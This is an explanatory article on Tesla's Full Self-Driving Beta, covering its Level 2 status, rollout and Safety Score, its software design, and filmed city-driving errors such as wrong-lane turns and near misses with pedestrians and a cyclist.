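# Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta in city driving: wrong turns, near misses at the curb, and the problem of evaluating supervised software

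## What FSD Beta was and what its drivers had to do

Full Self-Driving Beta, or FSD Beta, was driver-assistance software for city streets. Tesla sent it to a small group of customers in October 2020 and kept "beta" in the name until spring 2024. The driver entered a destination, and the software steered, braked, accelerated, stopped for red lights and made the turns. The driver had to watch the road the whole time and remained responsible for whatever the car did. The product grew out of Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system, which could follow a navigation route only on highways.

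Owners filmed their drives and posted the videos online. Some of those videos show the car picking the wrong lane, turning badly, or steering toward pedestrians, cyclists, posts and pillars until the driver took over. These interventions make the software hard to judge. The driver is supposed to catch its mistakes, so a drive without a crash is evidence about the car and the driver together, and drawing conclusions about either one alone takes some work.

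### Level 2, and what it asks of the driver

SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the car industry, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. They differ mostly in what the human must do. In its *SAE J3016 visual chart* (2021), Levels 0 to 2 are driver support. A Level 0 feature gives warnings or momentary help, a Level 1 feature steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 feature does both. At all three levels the driver must supervise constantly, and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. At Level 3 the car drives itself under limited conditions, but the human must take over on request. A Level 4 car also drives itself only under limited conditions, but it never needs a human to take over within them. A Level 5 car has no such limits. The 2021 revision of the standard reserved the term "automated driving systems" for Levels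 3 to 5 to stop people from confusing them with driver support, according to Autovista24's *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation* (2021).

A Level 2 system stays at Level 2 as long as a human has to supervise it, however well or badly it drives.

Tesla told the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) several times that FSD Beta was Level 2. California requires a permit for Level 3 and above, so after the October 2020 release the DMV asked Tesla to clarify what the software did, to make sure the company was not testing autonomous cars without a permit. Tesla's lawyer Eric Williams answered that "City Streets", the company's other name for the feature, kept the car firmly at Level 2, as Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current ‘Full Self-Driving Beta’ Will Always Be a Level 2* recounts.

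Tesla's letters were blunt about the limits. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes one from November 2020, which lists things the software could neither recognize nor respond to:

- debris on the road and other objects that do not move
- emergency vehicles
- construction zones
- big intersections without lights or signs, where several roads meet
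- occlusions, meaning things hidden behind other things
- bad weather
- complicated or adversarial vehicles in the car's path
- unmapped roads

That is a fair description of an ordinary city drive. In a December letter that The Deep Dive quotes, Tesla added that it did not expect improvements to shift the whole driving task to the system, even in the final release to all customers.

The letters deserve some suspicion, because a company that wants to avoid a permit has a reason to play its product down, but Tesla's engineers gave the same account on a call with the DMV on March 9, 2021. The California DMV (2021) released notes of that call after a public records request. They are an official's paraphrase, not a transcript. CJ Moore, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, told the officials that chief executive Elon Musk's talk of Level 5 by the end of the year did not match engineering reality.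 Moore said the cars would need to go something like one or two million miles per driver interaction to move to higher levels. Everyone in the program had by then driven a total of about 153,000 miles with the feature, which was far too few to show that the software met Moore's standard, even without a single driver interaction.

The driver had to make up for whatever the software lacked, with little time to do it on a city street. At 25 miles per hour a car covers about 37 feet every second, and cyclists, parked cars and curbs are often only a few feet from its path. If the wheel turned the wrong way, the driver might have a second or less to correct it. The driver also had to work out whether an odd movement was a mistake. A car that drifted right before an intersection might be lining up for a turn or heading into the bike lane. Taking over early meant nobody found out what the car would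 have done, while waiting left less time and room to correct a mistake.

After driving 15 to 20 miles with the software, a Florida owner wrote in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Full Self Driving FSD Beta Rolls Out To 1000 More Drivers* (2021) that the job was like supervising a brand new driver with a learner's permit.

Accounts of these drives use two terms that people often confuse. A disengagement occurs when the driver or the system itself switches the system off during a drive. An intervention is any steering, braking or accelerating by the driver to correct the system, whether or not it switches off. If the car is slow to move at a green light and the driver presses the accelerator, that is an intervention, but the system stays on. Switching the system off to pull into a driveway is a disengagement, even though the driver had nothing to correct. The two counts can differ a lot for the same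 drive. Tesla used "disengagement" more loosely. Moore told the California DMV that the company tracked both failures and deactivations, and called them all "disengagements". Tesla collected video of these events, then labeled and sorted it to improve the software.

### From a few dozen outsiders to 400,000 cars

The October 2020 release went to a small group of early-access users (Hetzner, 2021, *Musk aims to roll out full self-driving to Tesla owners this month*). On an earnings call three months later, Musk put the number at "almost 1,000 people" (Tesla North, 2021, *Tesla Has Almost 1,000 FSD Beta Testers Says Elon Musk*).

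Most FSD Beta drivers in early 2021 worked for Tesla. California DMV notes from March 2021 list 824 cars in the program across 37 states, 753 belonging to employees and 71 to people outside the company. Outside customers' videos of the beta that winter therefore came from a very small pool of drivers.

Tesla had phoned each of these participants to explain what the feature could and could not do. It was about to double the group to around 1,600 and was preparing a video for the newcomers instead of phoning them. Some would be referred by existing testers, and Tesla planned to vet them with insurance telematics (driving data recorded by the car). By early fall the group had reached roughly 2,000, mostly employees and devoted owners, according to Carscoops.

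In October 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects in the United States, pointed out in a letter to Tesla that people were using FSD Beta on public roads (NHTSA, 2021). The word "beta" usually suggests software that has not yet been released.

By then Tesla had begun letting owners request the software from the car's screen and ranking them by a number it called the Safety Score. MobileSyrup's *Tesla Full Self-Driving beta release end of the week says Musk* (2021) reported that Tesla planned to start with about 1,000 drivers who had a perfect 100, pause for several days to see how the software performed, and then move on to drivers with scores of 99 and below. At the last minute, Tesla delayed the release by a few days over concerns about the build. Tesmanian's *Tesla FSD Beta 10.2 Is Rolling Out to Cars* recorded that version 10.2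 went out on October 11, 2021 to owners with a score of 100 over at least 100 miles.

After that, access expanded quickly. Tesla's *Q4 and FY2021 Update* reports that FSD Beta was in a couple of thousand cars in the third quarter of 2021 and nearly 60,000 by January 2022. By September 2022 it had reached 160,000 owners in the US and Canada, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Tesla Rolls Out ‘Full Self Driving’ Beta*. Reuters' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta now available to all in North America* (2022) reported Musk's announcement on November 24, 2022 that anyone in North America who had bought the option could now request it. Drivers no longer needed a qualifying score. Tesla's *Q4 and FY 2022 Update* reports that about 400,000 customers had access.

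In about two years, FSD Beta grew from a few dozen outsiders, each briefed by phone, to a program that nearly any North American buyer could join from a touchscreen. The driver's duties did not change over that time. Tesla recalled the software in 362,758 cars in February 2023. In April 2024 it renamed the software FSD (Supervised), replacing "Beta" with a word that describes the driver's job.

### How the Safety Score chose drivers

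Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* page sets out the original method in full. The car measured five things:

- **W**, the number of forward collision warnings per 1,000 kilometers.
- **B**, hard braking: time spent slowing at more than 0.3 g, as a percentage of time spent slowing at more than 0.1 g.
- **T**, aggressive turning: time with a sideways acceleration above 0.4 g, as a percentage of time above 0.2 g.
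- **F**, unsafe following: time spent less than one second behind the car in front, as a percentage of time spent less than three seconds behind it. This counted only at 50 miles per hour or more.
- **D**, which was 1 if Autopilot had shut itself off after three warnings to an inattentive driver, and 0 otherwise.

A formula fitted to 9.6 billion kilometers of driving by Tesla's cars turned these into a predicted number of collisions per million miles (rounded here to four decimals):

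Predicted collisions = 0.6829 × 1.0234^W × 1.1273^B × 1.0196^T × 1.0014^F × 1.3180^D

Safety Score = 115.38 − 22.53 × predicted collisions

If all five factors are zero, the prediction is 0.68 collisions per million miles and the score is 100. With the other factors at zero, hard braking during 1% of braking time lowers the score to about 98, and a single forced shutdown of Autopilot lowers it to about 95. Tailgating has little effect on the score. Tesla capped F at 60%, and a driver at the cap with no other faults would still score 98.6.

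In a filmed test described in InsideEVs' *Tesla Safety Score needs work*, the driver could speed, ignore red lights and skip the turn signal without losing Safety Score points, but did lose points for braking, turning and following distance. The original Safety Score page made no exception for braking hard at a yellow light. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* shows that later formulas stopped counting such braking on cars with newer computers.

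A bigger problem is that the score measured the wrong skill. Tesla excluded driving on Autopilot from the formula, along with the three seconds after Autopilot switched off, leaving a measure of how smoothly someone drove by hand. Supervising software instead requires staying alert while doing very little, then reacting fast. Only D related to supervision, and it picked up only drivers who had already ignored three warnings. People who drive gently by hand may plausibly also supervise carefully, but the formula did not test this. Tesla still uses the score to adjust its customers' insurance premiums, which is a more natural use for it.

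### From cameras to steering wheel

Tesla explained the software's design at AI Day, a public event in August 2021. The car repeated the following steps as it drove.

The software started with images from eight cameras around the car. Its perception part consisted of neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules. They turned the images into a three-dimensional model of the car's surroundings, which Tesla called a "vector space". According to *Tesla AI day 2021*, a talk transcript published by pharath, this was a big change from about four years earlier, when the car mostly kept to one lane of a highway and the networks processed each image separately.

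At an intersection, a single truck may stretch across several cameras, so analyzing each image separately is not good enough. Tesla therefore merged the views with a transformer, a type of network that can combine information from many inputs. As Bouchard explains it, each point in the three-dimensional model acts as a query, and the network fills in that point from whichever cameras have relevant information. Using frames from only a single moment also gave inconsistent results, so the software had to combine frames over time.

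Tesla employed 1,000 people to label the examples the networks learned from, according to Full Stack Economics' *Tesla is finally getting serious about self-driving*. These workers labeled objects directly in the three-dimensional model, so they didn't have to mark the same object again in each camera's image.

FSD Beta took its route from a coarse, two-dimensional navigation map. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, uses maps accurate to centimeters, along with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Tesla used neither. Its map could indicate a left turn at the next street, but the software had to determine the exact position of lanes and curbs from the cameras while the car was moving.

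Planning chose the path and speed. CleanTechnica's *Observations on Tesla's AI Day* (2021) describes an example from the event in which the car has to move over two lanes before a traffic light to stay on its route. It lets a car on the left pass, changes lanes, and quickly changes again in time for the light. The last step, control, converted the chosen path into movements of the steering wheel, motor and brakes.

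In this design, a mistake can come from perception, planning or the map. If the car steers at a post, the post may have been missing from the three-dimensional model, which is a perception error, or the software may have modeled the post but chosen a path too close to it, which is a planning error. The map could also have sent the car down a lane that does not exist. The touchscreen drew a simplified picture of the surroundings, so a video that includes the screen offers some clues about which of these happened, but not proof.

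Version 12 replaced much of this structure on city streets with an end-to-end network, a single neural network trained to turn camera images into driving commands. According to Tesla's release notes, the change removed more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Musk had shown an early build in a 45-minute livestream in August 2023. He had to intervene once, when the car responded to a green left-turn arrow by starting to drive straight through a red light.

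In the older software, an engineer could in principle find the rule behind a bad turn and rewrite it. An end-to-end network has no line of code for the turn, so the developers have to change the training and then check whether the new network does better and whether it has become worse at something else. It is also much harder for someone outside the company to tell perception errors from planning errors, since the network may have no clear boundary between the two.

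### Versions 8 to 14

Tesla updated the software often, with seven releases in the last quarter of 2021. Videos made a month apart can therefore show noticeably different software. The dates below are for the first release to customers.

| Version | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | In use by early 2021 | Small group, mostly employees |
| 9 | July 2021 | Still the small group |
| 10 | September 2021 | 10.2 was the first for drivers admitted by Safety Score |
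| 11 | March 2023 | Same software for highways and city streets; followed the recall |
| 12 | Early 2024 | End-to-end network on city streets; "Supervised" replaced "Beta" |
| 13 | November 2024 | Only for cars with Hardware 4, the computer Tesla introduced in 2023 |
| 14 | October 2025 | Hardware 4 first; a "Lite" version for older cars from June 2026 |

Version 10 lasted the longest of the beta releases and changed considerably over that time. The build current at the general release in November 2022 was 10.69.3.1, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla “Full Self Driving” Beta Goes Out For Wide Release* (2022). Highway driving moved to an end-to-end network only in October 2024, with a late update of version 12. From version 13 on, the version a car runs depends on its computer as well as the date. Cars with Hardware 3, which Tesla had installed since 2019, stayed on version 12.6 until the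 Lite release. The newest version for customers in late August 2026 was 14.3.7, according to Lambert's *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026).

### The position in late 2026

Customers' cars still need a supervising driver. In the United States, the product is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In Europe, Tesla has renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

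Tesla's Robotaxi service now carries passengers with no driver or supervisor in the car in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida, including Austin, Dallas and Miami. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every car still has a safety driver. The taxis keep to fixed service areas, which fits the description of Level 4, and by August 2026 they were running version 15, which owners did not yet have. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how the software performs in an owner's car.

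Tesla aims to allow unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only in cars that join its taxi fleet and stay inside the fleet's zones, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026). Musk said in April 2026 that older cars with Hardware 3 cannot drive unsupervised, and he promised upgrades without giving a date. In October, Tesla skipped a popular shareholder question about those upgrades on its earnings call, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026).

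## Wrong lanes and wrong turns: Oakland, San Jose and San Francisco, 2021 and 2022

In March 2021 the YouTube channel AI Addict drew press attention with drives through San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose on version 8.2. John Bernal, who runs the channel, worked for Tesla until February 2022 and helped train the beta software, so he was experienced with it and not hostile to the company.

### Three cities on version 8.2

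The San Francisco drive was the mildest. The car failed to get through a roundabout. At an unprotected left turn, where a car has to find its own gap in oncoming traffic, the driver had to press the accelerator to get it moving. On some other turns it took such a poor path that the driver grabbed the wheel, according to Tesla North's *Watch Tesla’s Full Self-Driving Beta 8.2 Tackle Downtown San Francisco* (2021). The video fast-forwards through the parts the car handled easily, so viewers can't tell how often it had trouble.

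Oakland went much worse. Early in the 13-minute video the passenger praises the car for passing some double-parked cars instead of waiting behind them. The car then stops on the center line while trying to get into a left-turn lane, according to a Road & Track article that Touretzky (2021) quoted in *when technology doesn't work and lives are at risk*. AI Addict divided the video into chapters, which Jalopnik's *This Alarming Video Of Some Bad Tesla Autopilot Driving* reprinted. After the stop on the center line, the main errors run as follows:

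| Time in video | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 1:47 | Crossed solid lines |
| 4:23 | Turned right in the wrong lane |
| 5:02 | Came close to a head-on collision |
| 5:37 | Weaved |
| 8:09 | Took a wrong lane and ended up behind parked cars |
| 9:39 | Came too close to a curb |
| 10:39 | Went the wrong way |
| 11:13 | Waited too long at a stop sign |
| 11:36 | Hesitated over a left turn |
| 11:59 and 12:20 | Nearly collided, twice |
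| 12:42 | Came close to a wall or fence |

Two more chapters, at 2:05 and 6:46, mark disengagements, and another marks the alarm for the driver to take over immediately. According to Vice, the car at one point drove on the wrong side of the road and the system then switched itself off. For most of the near misses, the press accounts don't make clear whether the driver or the software avoided the collision.

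Vice is clearer about San Jose. In roughly half an hour of uninterrupted driving, the car made these mistakes, in this order:

1. It failed to pick a lane properly.
2. It pulled into a parking lane as if traffic used it, and waited behind a parked car.
3. It tried to drive down railroad tracks.
4. It headed for a curb. The driver intervened before it got there.
5. It entered a parking garage by mistake.
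6. It headed for the posts that separate the road from space for cyclists and pedestrians. The driver intervened again.
7. It cut off another vehicle and almost caused a crash.

Vice invited its readers to grade the drive as a driving test, which the software would plainly fail. That seems a fair verdict on the software alone. But a driving test candidate is supposed to manage without help, and on this drive the driver stopped two of the seven errors before they were complete. Waiting behind a parked car does little harm, and someone filming a test has a reason to let such an error continue. When the car cut off another vehicle, however, safety depended partly on a stranger who had no part in the test.

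### San Jose again, on version 10.2

InsideEVs' *Scary Tesla FSD Beta 10.2 Stress Test* describes AI Addict's return to downtown San Jose in October 2021 with version 10.2. The car again began by driving in a parking lane. It soon had trouble where several railroad tracks converge across the road. At a later intersection, where it should have gone straight, it wavered between going straight and turning left, which pointed it toward oncoming traffic and forced a disengagement. Less than a minute later, it nearly drove straight into a metal pole while turning right. InsideEVs does not say whether the driver or the car avoided the pole.

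Seven months of updates had not fixed the trouble with parking lanes and tracks. The Loop (2021) and The Drive's *Video Shows Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ Beta Still Has Serious Issues After Update* both noted that in December the car turned onto railroad tracks on another AI Addict drive in San Jose. The error appeared in March, October and December, so it is hard to dismiss as a fault in one build.

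A Model Y owner complained to NHTSA that on November 3, 2021, the car entered the wrong lane during a left turn and a driver in the next lane hit it. The owner reported getting an alert halfway through the turn and trying to steer back, but said the car forced itself into the lane anyway. Nobody was hurt, according to Teslarati, which thought this was the first reported crash on FSD Beta. This is one owner's account, and the claim that the car overpowered the driver most needs supporting data from the car.

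### The wrong way on a one-way street

In May 2022 Galileo Russell, who runs the YouTube channel HyperChange, filmed his Model 3 turning the wrong way into a one-way street, almost certainly in Seattle, on FSD Beta version 10.11.2. Jalopnik's *Watch A Tesla 'Self-Drive' Straight Into Oncoming Traffic* placed the street in Seattle, but Futurism placed it in San Francisco. The Autopian's *We Ask An Actual AV Engineer Why Two Recent Tesla FSD Videos* calls Russell a Seattle-area YouTuber, and one of its readers recognized the spot as Fifth Avenue, under the monorail. Russell had already tested the software under the Seattle monorail in September 2021, according to Vice's *How Tesla’s ‘Self-Driving’ Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics*.

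The street has two lanes running in the same direction with the monorail's pillars between them, and drivers can change lanes through the gaps, as Torque News explains. The cross street appears to be one-way from right to left, according to comments under The Autopian's article. Drivers can turn onto it only from the left lane, because a left turn from the right lane would cut across the traffic on the other side of the pillars. Russell's car was apparently in the right lane, where the only legal move was to go straight.

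The car approached the light at 15 mph. The route on the screen called for a left turn, but the car signaled right. As it crept up to the stop line, it switched to the left signal. Then it entered the intersection and turned right, the wrong way onto a one-way street.

Russell did not stop the turn. He swore, said "this is not good", and drove on until he found a place to turn around. Later in the video he called the episode an "L", slang for a loss, and "science".

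If the car was in the right-hand lane, the trouble started before the intersection, because the route required a left turn that this lane did not allow. A human driver who noticed too late would have gone straight and let the navigation reroute, which would have added a minute or two. Tesla had warned the California DMV in a 2020 letter about big intersections without lights or signs, but this one had a traffic light and several signs.

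### What went well, and where

All of these drives include some competent driving. Jalopnik wrote that the car did fine in plenty of places in Oakland, and called its ability to do any of this a colossal achievement. After watching the December drive in San Jose, The Loop's writer thought the software handled the vast majority of situations safely. InsideEVs reported on another owner's video, in which version 8.2 drove at night through busy city streets with crossing pedestrians and double-parked cars without an intervention, though owners choose which drives to post.

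After driving in San Francisco, Bernal said version 8.2 was better than 8.1 but still needed work for heavy city driving. At the end of the Oakland video, he said it did not work so well in major cities but was "actually pretty excellent when it comes to suburbs and rural areas" (Futurism, 2021).

He said much the same a year later in WBUR's *First Person* (2022), a radio interview. He trusted the system with his life on freeways, put the suburbs at "90% there", and said downtown was where things went wrong. His trust in the system on freeways is weak evidence about FSD Beta, because until version 11 the cars used separate, older software there. His comparison of the suburbs with downtown is more useful, since the same software was driving in both.

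Bernal also told WBUR that he might drive 30 or 40 miles without a disengagement, then repeat the route and have 10 or 20, which is one every 1.5 to 4 miles. He did not think the software was anywhere close to safe for an average consumer.

Russell was more cheerful. He titled the video with the wrong-way turn "Tesla's Self-Driving Software Is Getting Good". According to Jalopnik, he had 70% of his portfolio in Tesla.

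Jalopnik argued that the bad drives were useful because a Level 2 system gives little or no warning before it needs help, and a driver who has seen it fail and distrusts it will be readier to take over. On this view, a system becomes harder to supervise as it improves, because people relax. That is plausible for highways, where long quiet stretches dull attention. But in Oakland, errors were so frequent that the driver could hardly have relaxed, and the car still came close to several collisions.

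### Why turns are hard

On a straight street, the software mostly has to stay in its lane and keep its distance. A turn downtown adds several problems, and an early mistake makes the later steps harder.

The car has to be in a lane that permits the turn well before it reaches the light. Pavement arrows and signs show which lanes permit it, but the car may have passed them some time earlier. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's vision team, described this problem at AI Day. If the network remembers only recent moments, a long wait at a red light can push out the arrow that marked the adjacent lane for turns. Tesla therefore also saved what the cameras had picked up each time the car covered a fixed distance, according to pharath's transcript. A car waiting at a light covers no distance, so the wait doesn't push those memories out. Karpathy spoke five months after the version 8.2 drives, which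 may have used software without this feature.

An empty parking lane can also look like an open travel lane, and a car parked at the end of it looks a lot like the last car in a line of traffic. Tesla was still working on this a year after the San Jose drive. Its release notes for version 10.11, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta 10.11*, list a 17% cut in errors about whether a vehicle is parked.

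The software has to recognize a sign and work out which lane it governs. On Fifth Avenue, a one-way sign pointed left and another sign banned left turns. The ban applies to the right lane, and drivers on the other side of the pillars may turn left, so the signs only appear to conflict. A reader of The Autopian guessed that this apparent conflict had caused the software's error, which would explain why the car turned right.

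Lane markings usually stop at the edge of an intersection, so the car has to infer a curve from the lane it is leaving to the lane it should enter. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the planning team, said at Tesla's event that city streets rarely have structured lane lines at all. Before version 10.11, the network marked lanes as a "bag of points" that further processing had to group into lanes, which is difficult in the middle of an intersection, where lanes cross. From version 10.11, released in March 2022, the network traced each lane point by point and could represent lanes that cross.

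Rails make this worse because they are long parallel lines in the pavement, and they often run through an intersection where painted lines are missing. AI Addict called them "Railroad Lane Lines" in a chapter title for the October drive.

At an unprotected left turn, the software has to estimate how fast oncoming cars are going and whether any will give way. Elluswamy said the planner ran a copy of itself for every relevant road user nearby and considered more than one possible future for an oncoming car. If the software is too cautious, the car sits in the intersection until the driver presses the accelerator, as in San Francisco, and if it is too bold, the car cuts someone off. Selika Josiah Talbott, who studies autonomous vehicles at American University, watched videos of version 9 and told Consumer Reports that the right turns looked fairly solid but the left turns were "almost wild".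 That difference is to be expected, because a left turn normally crosses oncoming traffic and takes a longer path through the unmarked middle of the intersection.

Elluswamy called the planning problem "non-convex", meaning that two paths can both be good while everything between them is bad. Going straight is fine and turning left may be fine, but a path halfway between the two can lead into the cars waiting on the other side. Tesla's planner quickly tried out thousands of possible maneuvers and chose one based on safety, comfort and how easily it made the turn. If two options score almost the same, a small change in what the cameras pick up could flip the choice while the car is already moving. That would fit the wavering in San Jose and the changing turn signals in Seattle.

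**Reconciling the map with the cameras.** The navigation map may be out of date, and a camera may miss a sign because of glare or a truck. When they disagree, the software needs a rule for choosing between them. With version 10.11, Tesla stopped using map-based rules to work out where an intersection begins and ends, and relied entirely on the network's predictions. Tesla North's *Tesla 2022.4.5.21 Update Brings FSD Beta 10.11.2* (2022) reports that version 10.11.2 had the same release notes plus bug fixes, so the change applied to Russell's car. But the change concerned the extent of intersections, and does not show that Tesla had stopped using map data on one-way streets.

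### Perception, map or planning

An outsider can only infer which part of the software failed on these drives. Most of the errors have several possible explanations:

| Error | If perception failed | If the map failed | If planning failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a parking lane | Took parked cars for traffic | Wrong number of lanes | Chose the lane despite the parked cars |
| Headed down railroad tracks | Took rails for lane lines | Turn in the wrong place | Started the turn too early or too late |
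| Entered a garage | Took the entrance for a street | Turn in the wrong place | Started the turn too early or too late |
| Headed for a curb, posts or a pole | Missed the object or misjudged its position | Unlikely | Left too little room |
| Wavered between left and straight | Misread the lanes | Route did not fit the lane | Two options scored about the same |
| Turned the wrong way | Misread the signs or the green arrow | One-way direction missing or wrong | Did not check the path against the rule |

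The Autopian asked an anonymous engineer who worked on similar systems for another large carmaker about the wrong-way turn. The engineer said that even an ordinary navigation map, which Tesla does have, records which streets are one-way. The engineer also said the cameras had plenty of information, with a one-way sign, a no-left-turn sign, a sign allowing only straight travel, and a green arrow pointing straight up all in view.

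The information was very probably available from two sources, and it is unclear why neither prevented the turn. The engineer thought it looked like "a good old-fashioned software bug" but could not be more specific.

The engineer also guessed that the software kept going rather than hand back control because Tesla likes statistics that show few disengagements. A simpler explanation is that software can hand back control only when it detects a problem, and it may not detect one when it has misread an intersection. Version 8.2 had also told its driver to take over in Oakland, so Tesla was evidently willing to let its software hand back control in public.

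The Autopian's article suggested that the software compare the car's path with the map just before a turn, and refuse the turn if it leads the wrong way down a one-way street. Some readers objected that maps go out of date and that signs should take priority. That is a good reason not to let a map overrule a clear sign, but in Seattle the signs also prohibited the turn. The software could refuse any turn that either the map or the signs prohibit. The car would occasionally miss a turn because one of them was wrong, but that is much less dangerous than driving into oncoming traffic.

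The touchscreen can sometimes help narrow down the cause of an error. The Autopian's other example was a video from Denver in which FSD Beta tried to turn in front of an approaching tram. The screen showed a large vehicle coming, so the software had detected the tram, and the engineer could not explain why the car turned anyway. A reader pointed out that the trams there run against the direction of the one-way street, so the software may have drawn the tram correctly but misjudged which way it was moving, which would again be a perception error rather than a planning error.

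James Locke, an owner who drove the same test loops with each new version, found that version 8.2 repeated two mistakes from earlier loops, according to InsideEVs' *Has Tesla Full-Self Driving Beta V8.2 Improved Since Its Release?*. The car slowed for an intersection that was not there in one place and moved into a lane that did not exist in another. When a mistake recurs at the same spot, the cause is probably something permanent about the place, but that could be either a wrong map entry or pavement that confuses the car's perception.

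Drivers often name a cause with more confidence than the evidence allows. AI Addict titled the October near miss "FSD Fails to Detect Metal Pole", which attributes it to a perception failure. A pole missing from the car's screen would support that explanation, but the near miss alone would not, because the software could also have detected the pole and planned too tight a turn.

### Tesla's lane fix of August 2022

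Three months after Russell's wrong turn, Tesla changed how the software worked out lanes. Version 10.69 fed the lane network camera images along with coarse map data on how many lanes a road has and which lanes connect to which. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta v10.69 Release Notes* (2022) gives Tesla's figure for the result, a 44% lower error rate on lane layout than the previous model. Tesla evidently thought the cameras needed help from the map, particularly before the lanes come into view.

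A 44% cut leaves more than half of the errors, and a city drive involves many lane choices. Owners testing version 10.69.2 told Teslarati that their cars still took turn lanes when the route went straight. One of them, Sultan Rahaman, described a car moving at normal speed into a right-turn-only lane that led into a plaza. Lane selection was the main complaint about the next update, 10.69.2.2, according to Teslarati (2022). Similar errors continued after the beta. In 2025 NHTSA was investigating reports of turns from through-only lanes and attempts to enter roads past wrong-way signs, and a Tesla Robotaxi on a test ride in Austin tried to enter a one-way street incorrectly, according to OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi Test Rides Require Human Intervention After AI Driving Errors* (2025).

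## Steering toward people: Seattle and San Francisco, 2021 to 2023

Galileo Russell filmed his car making an unwanted right turn under the Seattle monorail, with people in the way, eight months before he filmed its wrong-way right turn into a one-way street. He posted the monorail video on September 14, 2021, according to Vice. Version 10 was three days old, and he was driving the monorail route five times to see how much the software had improved.

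### A right turn under the monorail

HotHardware's *This Shocking Video Of Tesla FSD Autopilot Almost Hitting A Pedestrian* describes the car in a single lane, with the monorail's columns on its left and a row of parked cars on its right. The route line on the screen ran straight ahead, but at an intersection the car swerved right, toward a side street and several pedestrians entering the crosswalk. A woman in red stopped abruptly. Russell, whose hands were hovering over the wheel, braked and took over before the car reached anyone. He raised a hand to the pedestrians and said sorry.

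Leaving the route was a lane error much like the ones in Oakland and San Jose. The wrong turn would have delayed Russell by only a minute or two if the car had waited for the people crossing the street. It was frightening because the car turned with people right in front of it. Jalopnik's *Two Unflattering Tesla Videos Got Taken Off Social Media Yesterday*, published after a copyright claim took a copy of the clip offline, said the car seemed to point itself right at the woman.

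HotHardware guessed that the lack of lane lines had confused the cameras and that the car veered right to follow the crosswalk. That could explain the turn, but not why the car made it despite the pedestrians. Press accounts mention the route line on the screen but not whether the screen also showed the pedestrians. Because Russell braked first, nobody can tell whether the car would have braked by itself.

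Russell was pleased with version 10 overall and complained that people took such clips out of context. David Zipper, a visiting fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who writes about car regulation, told Vice that he didn't care if the car drove safely 99% of the time if it headed for oncoming traffic, a pedestrian or a cyclist in the other 1%. The other runs help show how often the software fails on that street, but they don't make this turn less dangerous. Zipper's standard would suit a car with nobody supervising it. With a driver ready to brake, a 1% failure rate could be tolerable or disastrous, depending on how reliably drivers catch the failures. One catch by a man filming a test with his hands at the wheel is weak evidence of that reliability.

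In Berkeley, California, that same month, version 10 stopped for people well before they entered the crosswalk, and probably too early, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla FSD beta 10 shines on the streets of Berkeley, California*. Not Tesla App's *Tesla FSD Beta v10* describes another drive in which the car passed an adult and a child in the road without moving far enough to the left.

What happened in Berkeley does not establish that the software had learned about crosswalks or that Seattle was a fluke. Steve Casner, a NASA researcher who has spent decades studying how people interact with computer-controlled machines, warned against this kind of inference in his interview with Vice. A person who stops for pedestrians at one corner will very likely stop at the next, but the software may respond quite differently to two scenes that a person would describe as "pedestrians at a crosswalk."

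### A cyclist in San Francisco

Russell was at the wheel again in February 2022, driving through San Francisco on version 10.9. His passenger was Omar Qazi, who runs the popular pro-Tesla Twitter account Whole Mars Catalog. According to *‘Full Self-Driving’ Tesla Nearly Hits Biker Seconds After YouTuber Trumpets Beta Safety* (Day, 2022), Qazi had just said that an overnight software update could make thousands of people drive more safely. Russell started to answer, then broke off and lunged for the wheel because the car was veering toward a cyclist. *Watch Tesla's FSD Beta Almost Drive Into A Bike* (Loveday, 2022) reports that the cyclist was in the bike lane and that the incident occurs about 25 minutes into the video.

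Russell steered away. He asked whether they would have to cut that part, then insisted that the car definitely wouldn't have hit the cyclist. He may be right, but as Loveday pointed out, the driver's action usually makes it impossible to know what would have happened. Russell also said this after the danger had passed, and he had not been willing to leave the steering to the car a second earlier.

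Qazi went further and said the system had "functioned exactly as designed" because it had detected a potentially dangerous situation and beeped to get the driver's attention. Jalopnik's *This Tesla Using FSD Beta Trying To Drive Into A Cyclist* answered that the same system had created the danger by steering toward a cyclist who was in plain view. It compared Qazi's defense to praising someone for calling 911 while trying to stab a person.

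Qazi was right in the sense that a Level 2 system relies on the driver to catch its errors, and Russell caught this one. Tesla warned drivers that FSD Beta "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", in text that Not a Tesla App (2023) reproduces from a later version. But if that is what "as designed" means, the system works as designed every time a driver prevents a crash, whether the software makes such a mistake once a year or once a block, so this defense can't show that the error was acceptable.

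The beep is ambiguous too. A collision warning before Russell touched the wheel would suggest that the software had detected the cyclist. But Tesla's cars also chime when a driver overrides the steering, so a sound after the lunge might only mean that Russell had taken over. Press accounts don't establish which it was or say whether the cyclist appeared on the screen. Qazi's version is worse for Tesla, since it would mean that the software had located the cyclist and the car steered that way anyway.

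Russell argued that people who drive by hand constantly make their car avoid cyclists, so having to do it for one second on FSD Beta should be no surprise. Jalopnik replied that a human driver keeps to a path with nobody in it and doesn't have to stop the car from leaving it. Supervising is also harder than driving by hand, because Russell had to correct a movement he hadn't chosen.

### Detecting a person and yielding to one

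To yield to someone, the software has to detect the person, estimate their position and speed, predict where they will go, and decide who goes first.

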